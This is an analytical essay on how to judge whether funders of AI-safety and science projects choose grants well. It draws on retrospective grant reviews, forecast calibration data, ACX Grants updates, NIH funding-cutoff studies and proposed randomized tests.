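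These cases do not show how often a funder chooses well, because that would require looking at all its grants. If a funder has made 500 grants and describes five successes, the other 495 could be mostly useful or mostly wasted. A few successes can still justify the whole programme if they were valuable enough and would not have happened without the funding.

### Reviews that include the failures

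Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at what became of grants from two of the Long-Term Future Fund's rounds, November 2018 and April 2019. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. For each of the other 23, he searched the web and two forums, then compared what he found with what he thought the grant had been expected to achieve.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
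|---|---:|---:|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. The figure would be 74 per cent if the six grants with unknown outcomes had all succeeded too. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which is closer to the 41 per cent of the money that went to the eleven. The unknown outcomes matter because those six grants took more than a third of the money, and a lack of visible results did not always mean failure. When Sempere followed up with some recipients, he found that they had produced work but had not published it, or had put it where a quick search would miss it.

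The "as expected" rating is also a loose standard. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow got this rating because it kept the centre open and the case for the centre had hardly changed. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000 and did better than expected. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere could not tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

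He noticed that people who had already done similar work did significantly better, which supports funders who ask for a track record. But the pattern comes from one person's reading of 23 grants, made by a small group of fund managers whose successors may judge differently. When the fund closed in 2026, *Closing the LTFF* said the name was being retired mainly because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

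Later evidence on the fund is thinner. An informal search of about 20 minutes found that at least 14 of about 18 people with early-career grants were doing clearly relevant work. *Review of past grants*, however, describes a $100,000 grant the fund made to a company in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI system. Almost two years later there was no sign of the game. The application's evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but replied that most early-stage projects produce nothing and that money had been unusually plentiful in 2022.

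EA Funds asked recipients for progress reports every six months. It could have paid for the game in stages, but agreeing on the conditions can double the time it takes to evaluate an application.

An outside review can also assess a funder without examining the results of its grants. For *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview. It recommended both because they had good applicants or sound procedures, and found no clear reason to prefer one to the other. This helps donors choose a fund, but a fund with sound procedures can still pick projects that fail.

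### Forecasts about grants

Staff at Open Philanthropy often write predictions when they recommend a grant, such as a 70 per cent chance that the recipient will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 of these that staff had since marked as true or false. He used the Brier score, which for each prediction is

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

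The staff averaged 0.217. Their probabilities were mostly realistic, in that events they called 30 per cent likely happened about 30 per cent of the time. The exception was predictions made with more than 90 per cent confidence. Only a little over half of those came true, but there were just eight.

They were less good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Prieto measured this ability, called resolution, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. A forecaster would score equally well by sorting events into two equal groups, one in which 69 per cent happened and one in which 31 per cent did.

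Staff usually made these forecasts in seconds or minutes, so the score probably understates what a full investigation can reveal. But the score could also be too high, because the same person usually wrote a prediction and later judged whether it had come true, and staff had not yet judged hundreds of predictions whose dates had passed. The forecasts covered every cause Open Philanthropy supported, including farm animals, and were about events such as hiring staff or winning a commitment. An investigator could predict all of these correctly and still be wrong about whether the grant was worth making.

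### What ACX Grants bought

Scott Alexander has tracked his grant recipients for longer than most funders do. According to *ACX Grants Project Updates*, after one year they rated their own progress at 6.5 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". Alexander acknowledged that they might have been too modest when they applied or might be exaggerating now. The projects might also have actually gone better than expected, since the FTX Future Fund began making large grants just after he made his and supported several of the same projects.

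His second follow-up, *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, shows that the early self-ratings were a poor guide to later results. A team building software to check the design of clinical trials had rated itself 10 out of 10, then dropped the project for AI safety research after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another team had rated itself 5 after its plan for tutoring software ran into trouble, and later used parts of the work to found a start-up. The one recipient who had rated himself 1 gave the money back. Six of the first 24 projects listed sent no update the second time.

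Alexander spent about $3 million on two rounds of grants and tried to value the results. Start-ups that grew out of the grants were worth roughly $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5 per cent of them, or $2.5 million. Since only about a fifth of the grants went to start-ups, he reasoned that the charitable projects would be worth another $10 million if they had done equally well. He called this a sanity check, and it can't be more than that, because most of the start-ups' value came from one company and share prices don't measure how well charities did.

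The projects closest to existential risk are even harder to evaluate. Alexander was most impressed by the lobbying groups he funded, especially Good Ancestors, which he credits with getting Australia's government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. But he also suspected that lobbyists are good at sounding successful. Other grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent from outside, but they feared it was doing net harm by drawing attention away from better groups.

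He wrote that whenever he had liked an idea but could not see how it would pay off, his doubt almost always proved correct. Applicants with impressive credentials usually did better than small, unproven teams. Both observations suggest that reviewers can tell something about how a project will turn out from its application, but people remember their doubts differently once they know the outcome.

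### The applicants nobody follows

These reviews cover only funded projects. ACX Grants turned down 612 applicants in its 2025 round alone, and Alexander has not published what became of them. No other funder in the field seems to have published such a follow-up. Without one, a 48 per cent success rate is hard to interpret. If 45 per cent of the rejected projects would have done as well with the same money, the grant reviewers' choices made almost no difference to the success rate. If only 10 per cent would have, the reviewers chose very well.

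A few rejected projects can be traced because someone else paid for them. The start-up programme Y Combinator and an effective altruism programme in the Bahamas both rejected Manifold, a website where users bet on future events, before Alexander supported it, according to a Manifold team member's comment on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. Alexander now counts Manifold among his standout successes. It was once valued at $22 million, though it has struggled to find revenue.

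Linch Zhang wrote in the same discussion that other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects he had seen rejected. He did not report how those projects turned out.

Following every project that one funder rejected and another funded would help, but these projects are probably better than the average rejected proposal because the second funder selected them. The Long-Term Future Fund's closure makes it easy to collect more evidence. The fund has passed nearly all its applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission, and someone could record how the new evaluators judge them and what happens to the projects. Some of the fund's managers are taking part in the first Lightcone round, so the second opinions will not be fully independent.

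Looking only at funded projects can also hide funders' skill at choosing them. *Difficulties in evaluating the predictive validity of selection tests* describes the same problem in university admissions, where nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. Huber, Cohen and Staub add that the problem gets worse when selectors combine several measures, because a person admitted with a low score on one measure usually has a high score on another.

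In a simple example, a funder scores each plan and each team 0, 1 or 2, all nine combinations are equally common, and a project's result equals the sum of its two scores. Across all applicants, projects with plan scores of 0, 1 and 2 have average results of 1, 2 and 3. If the funder pays only for projects with a total of at least 2, the averages among funded projects are 2, 2.5 and 3. The plan's score then appears to matter half as much as it really does, because every funded project with a poor plan has an excellent team.

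This is a further reason for caution about the finding that NIH scores barely predict citations among well-rated grants.

### Scientists just above and just below the line

An applicant ranked 40th is usually much like one ranked 41st, but if the money runs out after 40 grants, only the higher-ranked applicant gets a grant. Economists can estimate how grants affected the people who received them by comparing many applicants just above and just below such a cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design.

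Agencies sometimes fund an application below the line or skip one above it. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference in results by the difference in the chance of funding:

(average result just above − average result just below) / (share funded just above − share funded just below).

If scientists just above the funding line publish 15.5 papers on average and those just below publish 15, and the agency funds 80 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, a grant adds one paper. This is the difference in papers (0.5) divided by the difference in the share of scientists funded (0.5).

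Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) used this approach in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* to study applications for the NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They attributed this to the fact that scientists who were turned down by the NIH often found money elsewhere.

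Research money as a whole may matter a great deal even though one more NIH grant to an established scientist changed little. Scientists who just missed a grant went on to publish almost as much, which suggests that a narrow rejection is weak evidence of a scientist's ability. The NIH result may not apply to newcomers in AI safety. Someone the Long-Term Future Fund turned down may have had nowhere else to apply for $40,000, in which case the grant would have made a larger difference.

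*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) compared scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant early in their careers. A near miss made them more likely to leave, and predicted a more than 10 per cent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. Those who stayed did better than the winners over the next five years, with about 16 per cent of their papers among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with about 13 per cent of the winners' papers.

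Some of this difference could arise without anyone improving. Suppose there are two groups of 100 scientists who all publish equally often. In each group, 15 per cent of the papers by 88 of the scientists are highly cited, and none of the papers by the other 12 are, so the group's overall rate is 13.2 per cent. If rejection drives out those 12 in one group, that group's rate rises to 15 per cent.

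Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the weakest performers from the winners as well, until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better, which suggests that the setback itself improved the work of those who persisted, perhaps because they tried harder or changed direction. This doesn't justify rejecting more people, because those who left may have included scientists who would have done excellent work, and losing one in ten promising applicants could harm a field that is short of experienced researchers.

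The main question about reviewers is whether the proposals they score high would do better than the ones they score low if both were funded. Near-miss studies can't answer this either, because they estimate the effect of funding on people whose scores were almost equal.

### What a decisive test would need

A fair test would start with scores that reviewers record before they know any results. MATS has such scores from 2026, when it gave applicants a combined score for research, technical and personal skills and sent roughly the top 600 to mentors for a final choice. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* checks, among other things, whether the scores predict how mentors ranked the applicants. Those rankings are opinions too, but in three years MATS could compare the careers of people just above and just below the cutoff. The Long-Term Future Fund also knew which of its decisions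 were close, and published disguised versions of them in *The Grant Decision Boundary*.

Choosing among projects near the cut-off by lottery would make the comparison between funded and rejected projects cleaner, but it would require many projects. If a funder picks 50 of 100 borderline projects at random, and 40 per cent of the funded projects succeed compared with 20 per cent of the others, the estimated benefit is 20 percentage points, give or take about 17. The test would need nearly 300 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30 and 20 per cent. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in its busiest reported year, so several funders would have to pool their results.

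Funders will be less willing to test the reviewers themselves, because that requires funding some proposals that scored badly. Fifty such grants, excluding any dangerous projects, would cost $1.85 million at the Long-Term Future Fund's former average of about $37,000 each. That is about a thousandth of what funders may spend on AI safety this year. If the low-scoring projects did as well as the high-scoring ones, funders could save a great deal of reviewing time. If the low-scoring projects did much worse, a rejection would deserve more weight than the evidence so far supports.

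Someone would then have to track every applicant, including those who left the field. A funder could ask applicants to agree to this when they apply, and could pay them for a short report each year whether or not they got a grant. If only the successful ones answered, the test would have the same weakness as MATS's alumni survey.

The hardest part of judging these projects is agreeing on what counts as success, because they aim to prevent a catastrophe. If a project lowers the chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 150,000 histories with the project and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference, but they can observe only one history. They must therefore use earlier signs, such as whether a team finished the work it planned, whether other researchers could build on it, and whether a developer or government changed what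 it did because of the work.

People can interpret even these signs differently. In the discussion of the failed video game, one commenter pointed to an earlier game about a runaway AI that had more than 450,000 players in 11 days, and said it had no traceable long-term effect. The evaluator of the failed grant replied that several people had discovered ideas about AI safety through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Anyone running a test would have to decide in advance how to interpret such signs. Because reviewers often disagree about proposals, each project would also need several judges, who should not know which projects received money or how they had scored.

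Better judging cannot solve the problem of rare successes. If one project in a hundred becomes another MATS, there is a 61 per cent chance that a group of 50 funded projects contains none. Funders could learn from such a test how often ordinary projects deliver what they promised without learning whether their reviewers can recognise the exceptional ones.
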